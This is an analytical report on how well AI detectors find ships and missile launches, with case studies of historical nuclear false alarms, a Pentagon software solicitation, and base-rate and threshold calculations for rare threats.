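Researchers built much of today's civilian technology to find fishing boats. In 2022 Paolo, Lin and colleagues published xView3-SAR, a dataset of Sentinel-1 images for detecting fishing vessels that do not broadcast their position. Its labels cover vessels and fixed structures at sea, and the public challenge built on it also tested how well software estimated ships' length and found ships close to shore. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) cites the dataset, and Sharma proposes it as the main outside test for any system that combines radar with AIS.

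A 2024 Global Fishing Watch study in *Nature* found that about 75% of the world's industrial fishing vessels are not publicly tracked. This is good evidence that a map made from AIS alone leaves out most of the industrial fishing fleet. It does not show that 75% of the fleet is fishing illegally, because many fishing vessels are not required to broadcast, as Grist notes.

Ai2's Skylight platform now does this kind of work every day for more than 300 organisations in about 70 countries. Grist reports that it detects about 290,000 vessels a week. An AI agent called Shippy searches the results for behaviour such as sudden disappearances from tracking and meetings at sea, then flags cases for people to review. A small coastguard might want help with that volume, but Grist's article does not give the share of flags that are wrong or the share of illegal vessels that go unflagged.

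### Four tests reported in 2026

Vinge and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, the European Union Satellite Centre and IBM, tested whether software could find ships in radar images compressed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They cut Sentinel-1 images from around 12 busy US ports into patches, and a classifier judged whether each patch contained a vessel. According to AIS data, exactly half of the 18,970 test patches contained one.

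The classifier found 7,974 of the 9,485 patches with vessels, a recall of 84%. It raised false alarms on 550 of the 9,485 patches without vessels, or 5.8%, so about 94% of its alerts were correct. That share would be lower on open ocean, where most patches are empty, because the test used equal numbers of patches with and without vessels. At a slightly higher threshold, recall fell to 79% and the false alarm rate to 2.5%.

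More importantly, the test also used AIS to decide whether a vessel was present. It labelled ships that were not broadcasting as "no vessel", so it counted each correct detection of one as a false alarm. The result therefore applies only to ships that broadcast AIS and does not show how well the software finds the unmatched vessels that navies and coastguards are looking for.

Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, avoided that problem by having an expert label the vessels by eye. They used 68 optical satellite images, not radar, of harbours, busy coasts and canals. Their detector is meant to run on a satellite, which takes more pictures than it can send to the ground. The detector would find the vessels, and the satellite would transmit only the useful parts of the image. The researchers ran the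 detector on a test board on the ground.

With a threshold of 0.10, the detector missed 17% of vessels, and about 25% of its detections were false. At those rates, it would find 83 of every 100 real vessels and produce about 28 false detections. With a threshold of 0.30, it would find 76 of the 100 and produce about 12 false detections. Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.10 would therefore find seven more vessels but also produce about 16 more false detections.

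Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what this satellite sends to the ground. A false detection wastes some transmission capacity, but a missed vessel may be lost for good. If the satellite sent only a small picture around each detection, nobody on the ground could see the 17% of vessels that the detector missed. Talbert's triage trap would then begin in orbit, before any analyst saw the image. Sending a larger square of sea around each detection would lose only 2% of vessels, because a missed ship often lies near one that the detector found. On the open sea, where ships are far apart, that advantage would mostly disappear. The safest option is to send the whole image with the background compressed, which keeps a blurred trace of every missed ship.

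The same test shows that performance can fall when a network is adapted to run on a satellite. The researchers converted the network to simpler numbers, a step called quantization, so that it would fit the satellite's processor. At the 0.30 threshold, recall fell from 84% to 76%, while precision stayed almost the same. The converted network still responded to many of the ships it now missed, but scored them below the threshold. Testing only the original network would have overstated the number of ships found by eight in every 100 present.

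The highest scores come from Orca AI's shipboard camera system, which monitors the sea around a vessel and alerts the crew to other traffic. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, tested it on an 828-nautical-mile voyage in the Mediterranean. MarineLink's *AI at Sea* reports a precision of 94% and a recall of 98.6% across 739 targets, including small craft and craft that radar detects poorly. If all 739 were real vessels, the system missed about 10 and raised about 46 false alerts. This is a strong result, but it covers only one voyage, in one sea and one season, with one camera installation. The system may do worse in fog or in a crowded Asian strait.

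The fourth test concerns boats that try to look harmless. In the Red Sea, Houthi forces have attacked ships with uncrewed boats disguised as fishing craft, some carrying dummies as crew. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied a defence that combines a shore camera with radar. The software estimates an approaching boat's type from the camera image, then flags the boat if it moves too fast for that type or approaches the protected site too quickly.

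No public collection of such attacks exists, so Reifschneider added simulated attacks to the recorded AIS tracks of harmless boats, using the tracks in place of radar data. The closing-speed check caught 94% to 95% of attacks in which a boat that looked recreational turned straight towards the site from within four nautical miles, at 15 to 20 knots. A check on speed alone caught 12%, because many pleasure boats travel that fast. An attacker could escape both checks by approaching slowly, but would then need about 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles. A late turn towards the site could cut the warning time to about a minute.

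The two checks together raised false alarms on 4.9% of harmless traffic overall and on 12.3% of recreational boats. If 200 recreational boats approached a site each day, the checks would raise about 25 false alarms, compared with about 10 at the overall rate. Guards would have to deal with these alarms from the same kind of boat that an attacker might imitate.

| Test | Sensor and setting | What counted as correct | Result |
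|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge and colleagues | Satellite radar, waters around 12 US ports | Saying whether a patch held a ship that was broadcasting AIS | 84% recall, 94% precision |
| Goudemant and colleagues | Satellite optical images, harbours and coasts | Drawing a box over a vessel that an expert had labelled | 83% recall, about 75% precision at the low threshold |
| Lloyd's Register trial of Orca AI | Camera on one ship, one Mediterranean voyage | Detecting other traffic around the ship | 98.6% recall, 94% precision |
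| Reifschneider | Simulated attacks, AIS tracks in place of radar | Flagging a disguised attack | 94–95% of direct attacks at 15–20 knots; false alarms on 4.9% of harmless traffic |

The table can't be used to rank these systems because the tests differed too much. Orca AI's camera recorded nearby ships from sea level, while the satellites took images from hundreds of kilometres up. Two of the tests reported 94% precision, but one used a set in which exactly half the image patches contained ships, and the other used whatever traffic the ship met. Reifschneider's 4.9% is the share of harmless traffic that was flagged, whereas Goudemant's 25% is the share of detections that were false, so the first figure could be much lower even if the system were worse. A fair ranking would require testing every system on the same ships, against the same correct labels, and with the same weight given to each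 kind of mistake.

### Where the errors concentrate

Ships are harder to detect near the coast because docks, rocks, breaking waves and port equipment produce bright radar marks that resemble ships, and moored boats may merge with the quay. Sharma warns that a detector can be precise offshore and still fail near the coast, where governments often care most. Vinge and colleagues left ships within a kilometre of the shore out of their test, while Goudemant and colleagues used almost only coastal scenes in theirs. This difference could explain part of the gap between their precision figures.

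Small boats are harder to detect. A 15-metre boat covers only one or two pixels in a Sentinel-1 image, and speckle can hide it. Vinge and colleagues found worse results for smaller vessels on most of their tasks. For ships under 100 metres, the typical error in estimated length was 60% of the ship's real length, compared with 14% for ships over 300 metres. If software estimates a 40-metre boat's length at 64 metres, it may fail to match the boat with its AIS record.

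These errors carry over into identification. Vinge and colleagues' classifier sorted ships into three broad groups: cargo ships, tankers, and a mixed group of fishing, towing and diving vessels. It was right 62% of the time, and it was mostly separating ships longer than 100 metres from shorter ones. Goudemant and colleagues used much sharper optical images and 43 vessel types, but their system still assigned the wrong type to about one in seven of the vessels it detected. At the 0.30 threshold, it would find 76 of 100 vessels and name the right type for about 65. Four types made up 80% of the vessels, so the detector had few examples of the rest. A rare type of warship could easily be among these poorly tested types.

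Telling one particular ship from another is harder still. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) used the CogniSAT-6 satellite to photograph the same waters twice, usually a few days apart. Software then matched ships longer than 60 metres between the two images by position and size. In one pair, it found 97% of the possible matches when any ship of similar size in a similar place counted as correct, but 38% when the AIS identity also had to agree. Similar ships often wait in the same anchorage, so the software can match a ship to a different one that has taken its place.

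Rough seas cause more errors in radar detectors, and clouds cause more in optical ones. In a cloudy pair of images of Port Said in Egypt, Castro Traba and colleagues' software matched only 9 of the 30 ships that were in both images according to AIS. Errors in the satellite's pointing can be just as harmful. The software at first matched none of the ships in this pair because it had miscalculated where the images overlapped, and the researchers had to switch off the overlap check to get any matches.

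When a ship broadcasts a false AIS position, its radar mark becomes an unmatched vessel. If the false position falls near another ship that is not broadcasting, the software may wrongly treat that ship as identified. Analysts at Pole Star Defense, a company that sells tracking services, counted fewer than 200 incidents of false AIS data on an average day between 2022 and mid-2024. By 2026 the daily count regularly exceeded 400, with peaks above 1,100, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* (2026). In the most common kind of incident, a ship broadcasts a fixed false location.

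Pole Star also counted 266,119 gaps in AIS broadcasts between January and May 2026, of which 33,045 lasted more than a week. It rated only 1,913 of the 102,075 vessels it studied as high or very high risk. The company has a commercial interest in the problem and used its own risk rating. But if the counts are roughly right, gaps are far too common to be good evidence of wrongdoing. A system that flagged every gap would send analysts more than 1,700 cases a day.

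Bad AIS data also affects the tests, because developers often use AIS to label their images. When Vinge and colleagues checked about 2,500 single-ship images by hand, they kept 2,010. They rejected images where, for example, the ship was not where AIS reported it, its length did not fit, or a second ship was in view. If a similar share of labels is wrong in unchecked datasets, wrong labels account for some apparent detector errors and possibly some apparent successes.

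### What a comparison with human analysts would need

The four tests compare software with an answer key. None compares it with an analyst who has the same images and the same amount of time, so they don't show whether AI makes fewer mistakes than people do.

MarineLink describes a study of 139 ships using Orca AI, in which the most serious close encounters fell by 52% between the first months of use and months 10 to 12. Close encounters are a more direct measure of safety at sea than recall. But crews gain experience over a year, and routes and seasons change, so some of the fall might have happened without the software.

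In a study for the Department of Homeland Security, RAND assessed the department's existing surveillance abilities, the use of AI to improve them and the commercial market for surveillance technology. It found gaps that limit how well parts of the department can do their jobs.

A conclusive test would need a record of the ships present that did not depend on AIS. Researchers could place boats of known size at known positions, including small fibreglass ones with their transmitters off, and send an aircraft to record all other traffic as the satellite passed. The images should come from coasts and seasons absent from the detector's training data. As Sharma points out about splitting datasets, two patches from the same image share the same waves and traffic, so a detector trained on one and tested on the other has an easier task than it would at sea.

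The researchers would then randomly assign analysts to work with or without the detector, and also score the detector alone. They would count errors separately for each type of vessel, near and far from shore, and in calm and rough seas. They would also score each claim separately, because a tool might help analysts find vessels but lead them to match more of those vessels with the wrong AIS track.

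The answer might still depend on the user's needs. In an invented example, unaided analysts find 88 of 100 ships, make 5 false reports and need a full shift, while analysts with the detector find 90, make 15 false reports and finish in two hours. A coastguard with one patrol boat might prefer the unaided analysts, because every false report could send the boat the wrong way. A navy watching a whole ocean might prefer the assisted analysts and use the spare time to check doubtful reports. AI would clearly have lowered error only if the assisted analysts missed fewer ships without making more false reports, both for small boats near the coast and for large ships in open water.

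The US Coast Guard proposes a narrower test of automated target detection for search and rescue with a company called LOOKOUT, according to ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Eyes AI for Search and Rescue*. The trial is meant to produce data for lateral range curves, which show how the chance of detecting an object changes with the distance at which a searcher passes it. Search planners have long used such curves for human lookouts. If the Coast Guard tested the software and human lookouts on the same targets in the same conditions, it could compare their curves directly.

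## How missile warning has failed and what AI could change

The public evidence on missile warning comes mostly from false alarms that officials later investigated. Radar software misidentified the rising moon as an attack in 1960, test data reached live computers in 1979, a chip corrupted messages in 1980, a Soviet satellite registered sunlight on clouds as missile plumes in 1983, and Russian crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile in 1995. All five happened on military systems in service, and each time people concluded that the alarm was false before anyone fired a missile.

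The causes matter for AI because most of the models now under discussion would work on sensor data, and in 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked correctly. The fault was in the computers and communications equipment behind them.

### The moonrise over Greenland, 1960

The first site in the US Ballistic Missile Early Warning System was a radar station at Thule in Greenland. Planners expected the system's three sites to give at least 15 minutes' notice before missiles landed, according to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. On 5 October 1960, soon after Thule began operating, it signalled a massive Soviet attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the stated certainty as 99.9%. *BMEWS*, a technical account of the site, describes the display at NORAD headquarters as a map of North America on which an ellipse marked the probable impact area.

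The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Radars judge distance by timing echoes, and an echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. By then the radar has sent out more pulses, so software can mistake the late echo for a quick reply to a recent pulse. For example, if a radar's distance count started again every 3,000 miles, it would place the moon 2,000 miles away, because the actual distance of about 239,000 miles is 79 times 3,000 with 2,000 left over. The error occurred without any part breaking, because the designers had not prepared the software for the moon.

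The best-known evidence against an attack was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was at the United Nations in New York. Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's deputy commander, asked where Khrushchev was, reasoned that the Soviet Union would not attack the city its leader was visiting, and called off the alert. This version comes from *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, an article on the popular history site Today I Found Out, so its details are less certain than those of the later American cases. The false alarm itself is well documented, including in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), a declassified Pentagon study by the Institute for Defense Analyses.

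### Test data in the live system, 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a mass missile attack on North America. Someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live warning system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The scenario was convincing because engineers had designed it to resemble a real attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles, and ended the alarm within minutes. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80* (2012) records that US strategic forces had by then begun to take alert measures.

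The alarm had reached the second of three levels of consultation described in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). In the first, a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts evaluate the data. In the second, a threat assessment conference, more senior people join them, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and forces take first steps to survive an attack. The third, a missile attack conference, brings in the president, and nobody had called one by October 1980.

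NORAD responded by building a separate $16 million test centre with duplicate computers, so engineers could simulate attacks without touching the live warning system.

### The faulty chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command post also received reports of submarine-launched missiles.

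The fault was in a device that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so a field of four zeros could become 0002 or 0220. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985) gives the chip's price as 46 cents. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

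Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the order that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers from one another. Checking the satellites and radars was possible only because Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD.

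Some of the response continued anyway. According to a declassified memo in the National Security Archive, the national emergency command aircraft taxied into take-off position before an officer told it to wait. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

Three days later NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning returned. Some bomber crews started their engines again, but this time officers kept the alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). NORAD then switched to a backup computer. Its permanent fixes included an automatic check for corrupted messages, a display of outgoing warnings and a line-test message with no space for missile numbers. Strategic Air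 Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

The two official judgements of these events differ. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the bad data. GAO wrote that the recent false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both can be right, since starting bombers' engines falls far short of attacking, but a rival who noticed might have begun its own preparations. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether, in the confusion after the error was discovered, crews busy tracing false data could have recognised a real attack.

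### How often crews had to rule out an attack

Hart and Goldwater also published conference counts that are still unusually detailed for a warning system in service. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences about sensor changes and about detections that were neither threatening nor ambiguous. They held another 147, roughly two a week, about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference.

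Two of those four were the test data of November 1979 and the faulty chip of June 1980. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine missile launch. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* probably describes this alarm. Odom, a White House aide, said afterward that he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The early track of one gave a range of possible impact points that included the United States.

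These figures show how often people met. Calculating a false alarm rate from them would also require knowing how many heat sources and radar echoes the system examined. The figures don't cover launches it missed, and they are old. Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that "false events have not stopped", but gave no number in his public testimony.

### Petrov's five missiles, 1983

The public account of the Soviet alarm comes mainly from statements Stanislav Petrov and a retired commander made years later. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from a new network of warning satellites. The screens showed one missile rising from the United States, then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable.

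Petrov told his superiors that the warning was a false alarm. He thought the United States would start a nuclear war with far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Staff who watched the satellite's images directly could not see a plume. Ground radars would have detected real missiles some minutes later, and they found none, but Petrov had to report before then. He later said he had been far from certain.

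Investigators attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds. Soviet satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a missile's plume would stand out against dark space. That night the sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up so that the reflections were bright enough to pass for plumes. Petrov reached the right answer by reasoning from the number of missiles, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with five.

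### The Norwegian research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket climbing from Norway. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. It was bigger than the research rockets that usually flew from that site, and its early flight resembled that of a missile launched from a US submarine. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

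The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose portable nuclear command terminal was activated. Further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and officers ended the alarm within minutes. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the terminal for the first time. Analysts still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. The crews lacked a document that another part of their own government already had, so a more sensitive radar would not have helped.

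### Where trained models could enter

*Rejecting background heat* has the strongest claim to operational use. A model could learn from many recorded scans how fires, sunlit clouds and sensor noise differ from a rocket plume in brightness, growth and movement. On 23 September 2025 the Space Force accepted a new release of its FORGE ground software for operations at the 11th Space Warning Squadron. An executive at SciTec, the contractor, said the system had "AI/ML throughout the stack" and was detecting more and stealthier threats (Oxford, 2025, *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*). He gave no error rates and did not say which tasks the trained models perform. Greater sensitivity could also produce more false tracks. Northrop Grumman's machine-learning filter for false missile tracks, which Agahi describes, was still in development in 2024.

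*Separating closely spaced objects* matters when a missile releases several warheads or decoys, or sheds debris. A sensor records each distant object as a small blurred spot, and spots that are close enough merge into one. Software can test whether two objects explain the merged spot better than one does. Along a single line of pixels, the two-object version is

brightness at x = a₁ × h(x − x₁) + a₂ × h(x − x₂)

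where h is the known shape of the blur, x₁ and x₂ are the objects' positions, and a₁ and a₂ are their brightnesses. A second object always lets the software match the pixels at least as closely, because it has more numbers to adjust. The software must therefore demand a bigger improvement than random noise would produce. If it demands too little, it reports one warhead as two, and if it demands too much, it reports two as one. A trained model could learn a better test from thousands of simulated spots. The Pentagon is seeking software for this task, and says that its existing tools struggle with it.

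*Identifying missile types* has long been partly automated. Hart and Goldwater report that US satellites were already comparing infrared signatures with those of known Soviet missiles in 1980. A trained model might use the whole curve of brightness over time instead of a few measurements, which could help when cloud hides part of the burn. Agahi lists signature comparison among the possible uses of AI, but no public source shows that a trained model does this in US missile warning today.

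*Directing sensors* means choosing which satellite or radar should look where, and for how long. Each sensor can examine only part of its area closely at any moment, so time spent on a doubtful track leaves less time for the rest of the sky. Researchers have trained models in simulation to schedule telescopes that track satellites. Using AI to direct sensors for missile warning appears to be only a proposal. A model that wrongly gives a track low priority may also stop collecting the data that would reveal the mistake.

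### The Pentagon's request for a synthesis engine

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for software that merges satellite images, radar, live video, maps and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. Companies had until 24 September to respond to the request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The project is therefore at the stage of choosing and building prototypes, although a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without further competition.

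DIU requires the software to display data within five seconds of its arrival, with a goal of two seconds. The software must handle a normal load of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute and bursts of about 5 gigabytes a minute, around 200 times as much. Its alerts must include confidence scores, and its outputs must show the reasoning behind them and where the data came from.

DIU also requires the alerts to support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". As these terms are usually used, only the automated workflows would run without a person to approve or stop the software's actions. DIU does not say which workflow should apply to which kind of threat. The same software is to feed operators' screens and send data directly to automated command systems.

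The difference between these modes would have mattered a great deal on 3 June 1980, when officers needed minutes to telephone NORAD, compare displays and notice that the numbers made no sense. A machine can pass on an alert in five seconds, but a person needs longer to question it. Reducing the delay from five seconds to two would save only three seconds of a 30-minute missile flight. Automating work that analysts do by hand would save more time, which they could spend checking the warning.

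The request sets numerical limits on delay and data volume but none on missed launches, false alarms or calibration. Companies that reach the second round will receive more detail, which may include such limits. DIU will favour companies that can show measured gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems and have tested their models on representative cases. DIU also requires documents that let the government evaluate the models and their training data.

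DIU would also favour products that support automated retraining and deployment. This could help the software keep up with new missiles, but each update might change which errors it makes. Command posts could also be running different versions. Bowsher warned of a similar problem in 1985, when NORAD and the other command centres processed data differently and could have reached different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known of this since 1980, and about half of the differences remained.

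### Whether a model would have caught the past failures

A trained model would probably have helped most with the false alarms caused by the moon and sunlit clouds, where software misread a natural signal. Even then, the benefit would have depended on whether its developers had thought to include such signals in the training data.

| False warning | A model could have caught it if | It could have repeated or worsened it if |
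|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 1960 | Its training data included earlier moonrises | Developers had trained it before the radar had seen one, or on simulations without a moon |
| Test data, 1979 | It checked that each detection came from a live sensor | It judged only whether the data looked like an attack |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | It compared NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data | It merged the conflicting messages into one plausible report |
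| Sunlit clouds, 1983 | It had learned from similar reflections | The alignment was new to it and the spots resembled plumes |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | It had the launch notice, or could answer "unknown type" | It had to choose the closest match from a list of known missiles |

The 1979 case is the most awkward for supporters of AI. Nobody has recordings of a real mass nuclear attack, so a model trained to recognise one must learn from simulations, and in 1979 a simulation entered NORAD's computers. A better-trained model would have declared an attack more confidently. Tracking the data's provenance, as DIU requires, would have been a stronger defence than pattern recognition, as long as the test data carried a label that the software could not lose.

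In 1980 a perfect model of the sensor data would have made no difference, because NORAD's analysis was already correct and the chip corrupted the result afterwards. An AI tool at the receiving end might have detected the conflict, but so would a fixed rule that compared two numbers, which is much easier to test. A chatbot that summarised the messages could have done harm by describing "a changing number of submarine missiles". This fluent, roughly accurate summary would have hidden the disorder that led officers to recognise that the data were wrong.

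The Greenland radar's 99.9% measured how well the echoes fitted the software's criteria for an attack, which did not account for the moon. Confidence scores in general can mislead in this way. A modern model can give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training data.

### The claim that AI would reduce both kinds of error

Supporters hope that AI will reduce both false and missed warnings. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) summarise their argument that accurate and timely warning could give leaders more time to consider a response. They also report the opposing view, that automated systems may act so fast that a conflict escalates before people can intervene.

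As with ship detectors, changing the threshold on one sensor reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem" in 1980. Reducing both kinds of error requires more information or better use of existing information.

A second sensor can reduce both missed missiles and false alarms, as an invented example shows. Suppose a sensor detects a strong signal from 90 of 100 missiles, a weak signal from 9 and nothing from 1. Of 10,000 harmless events, 10 give a strong signal and 90 a weak one. If the sensor reports only strong signals, it misses 10 missiles and raises 10 false alarms. If it also reports weak signals, it misses 1 missile but raises 100 false alarms. With a second sensor of the same quality whose errors are independent, an alert could require at least a weak signal from both. The pair would then miss about 2 missiles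 and raise about 1 false alarm, compared with 10 of each for a single sensor that reports only strong signals.

This is the strongest argument for the tools that DIU wants. But the gain in the example comes from a second sensor and a simple rule, and requires no trained model. AI is worth adding only if it extracts more information from the same sensors, for instance by learning which combinations of weak signals are typical of missiles. The gain from the second sensor shrinks if the sensors share a cause of error.

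The lack of real attack data is a reason for caution about using AI in missile warning. Recordings of real launches let developers train and test a model on single rockets, but not on hundreds of nuclear missiles rising together while an enemy jams radars and attacks satellites. DIU treats the ability to generate synthetic data as an advantage. Simulations are useful, but a model may learn features that exist only in the simulator, such as plumes that are too regular or noise that is too clean. It would then score well in simulated tests but perform worse in reality, and the tests would not reveal the problem.

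Unfamiliar missiles create a related problem because they may burn for an unusual time or manoeuvre in a way that no recorded missile has. A model trained to dismiss tracks that don't resemble known missiles could raise fewer false alarms but miss a real launch of a new type. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that older safety reviews assumed people could adequately test the technology, and that this may no longer hold. It calls for regular independent reviews that take account of AI.

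On present evidence, AI could plausibly reduce false tracks from clouds, debris and noise, because those events are common enough for it to learn from. Whether it would also reduce missed attacks is much less certain. Each claim needs separate proof, and a drop in false tracks could conceal a failure to reduce missed attacks.

### The results that would settle it

Public information on US missile warning systems covers the causes of several old false alarms, the number of warning conferences held during 18 months of 1979 and 1980, a contractor's general claims about FORGE, and the limits DIU has set on delay. No public source gives the recall, false alarm rate or calibration of a trained model in operational missile warning.

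A useful trial would run the current software and the new model on the same archived sensor data, including past false alarms and launches not used to develop either one. The developers would have to freeze the model first so they could not adjust it after seeing the answers. Testers would report missed launches for each class of missile and false tracks per day for each sensor. They would also check whether alerts given 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time.

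Some parts of the trial should be deliberately difficult. Testers could withhold every example of one missile type from training, then check whether the model detects that type and flags it as unfamiliar. They could place simulated missiles in real recordings of cloud, fires and sensor noise, using a different simulator from the one that produced the training data. They could also recreate the failures of 1979 and 1980 by inserting test data that isn't marked as such and corrupting messages between computers.

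An independent body with security clearance could publish only the difference between the new model's results and the old software's, so governments would not have to reveal how well their satellites work. It might report, for example, that the new model raised 40% fewer false tracks and missed no additional launches. It would also need to state how many launches the trial covered, since a handful would be too few to show that misses are rare. The wider claim about AI would gain support if the improvement held for missile types left out of the model's training data. An improvement only on familiar missiles would show just that the model can filter out routine false tracks.

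## What error rates mean for rare events and how much testing can show

A detector that seldom makes mistakes can still be wrong in most of its alerts if real threats are rare enough. Rare threats also make a detector hard to test, because a few dozen real examples cannot show that it almost never misses one. Both problems are worse in missile warning than in the search for ships. US test rules require much of the evidence that would help but set no numerical limits on error. The Pentagon office that oversees this testing lost about three-quarters of its civilian posts in 2025.

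### Why most alerts for a rare threat are false

Precision depends on recall (r), the false alarm rate per harmless case (f) and the base rate (b). If a detector examines N contacts, N × b of them are real threats, and it flags a share r of those. The other N × (1 − b) are harmless, and it flags a share f of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts cancels out N:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

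In a hypothetical case, 10 of 10,000 contacts are real threats. The detector has 95% recall and a false alarm rate of 5% per harmless contact.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless contacts | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |
| Total | 509 | 9,491 | 10,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 509 alerts, or about one in 54, are correct. Harmless contacts outnumber threats by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

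Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is misleading when threats are rare. This detector judges 95% of contacts correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would score 99.9%, because 9,990 of the contacts are harmless. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the Department of Defense's testing of military AI in realistic operating conditions, lists accuracy alongside precision and recall. If a supplier quoted only accuracy, a buyer would learn almost nothing about how well the system detects a rare threat.

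Better recall would barely increase the share of alerts that are correct. Even with 100% recall, only one alert in 51 would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise that to about one in six, and the rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the alerts to be correct.

The alerts are still useful, because an analyst who checks all 509 will usually find nine or ten threats, and each of the other 9,491 contacts has only about a one in 19,000 chance of being a threat. But the analyst must dismiss about 53 false alerts for every real one, and may start dismissing every alert. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, treats crews' distrust of the computer as a hazard in missile defence, along with faulty or old training data.

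The base rate is far lower in missile warning. Suppose infrared satellites examine a million heat sources a day, or about 3.65 billion in ten years. To limit false warnings to one in that time, the system could mistake no more than one source in 3.65 billion for an attack. Even at that rate, if a real attack came once a century and the system always detected it, there would be ten false warnings for each real one. An officer who dismissed every warning would be right ten times out of 11, but the one error would be dismissing a real attack.

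### Setting the threshold

The table shows how many threats the same invented detector would miss, and how many false alerts it would raise, among the 10,000 contacts at each of four thresholds.

| Score needed for an alert | Recall | False alarm rate | Threats missed | False alerts | Extra false alerts for each extra threat found, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.02% | 5 | 2 | – |
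| 0.8 | 80% | 0.5% | 2 | 50 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 500 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 15% | 0.1 | 1,500 | 2,500 |

Lowering the threshold finds more threats, but each additional one brings more false alerts than the last. Suppose a patrol flight goes out for every alert. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 wastes 300 more flights for each extra threat found, so it makes sense only if missing a threat is worse than wasting 300 flights. A coastguard looking for illegal fishing might stay at 0.8, while a navy guarding a port against explosive boats might accept 0.5 if it had enough aircraft.

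An inexpensive second check can make the 0.5 threshold a better choice than the 0.8 threshold. Suppose analysts order a sharper satellite image before sending an aircraft, each image costs a fiftieth as much as a flight, and the images rule out 95% of the harmless contacts without dismissing any real threat. At the 0.5 threshold, the 509 images would cost about as much as 10 flights, and 25 flights would still go to harmless contacts. Including the flights to real threats, the patrols would find 9.5 threats for about the cost of 45 flights. At the 0.8 threshold without the images, they would find 8 threats for the cost of 58 flights. The calculation assumes that the ship is still within reach when the image arrives.

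For a nuclear warning, the right threshold depends on what the alert triggers. An alert that only brings duty officers to a conference takes a few minutes of their time, so a low threshold is reasonable. US command posts held about two conferences a week on possible threats to North America in 1979 and early 1980. Moving bombers in response to an alert is riskier, because a rival may see them and respond. If a false alert leads a president to consider retaliation, millions of people could die, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

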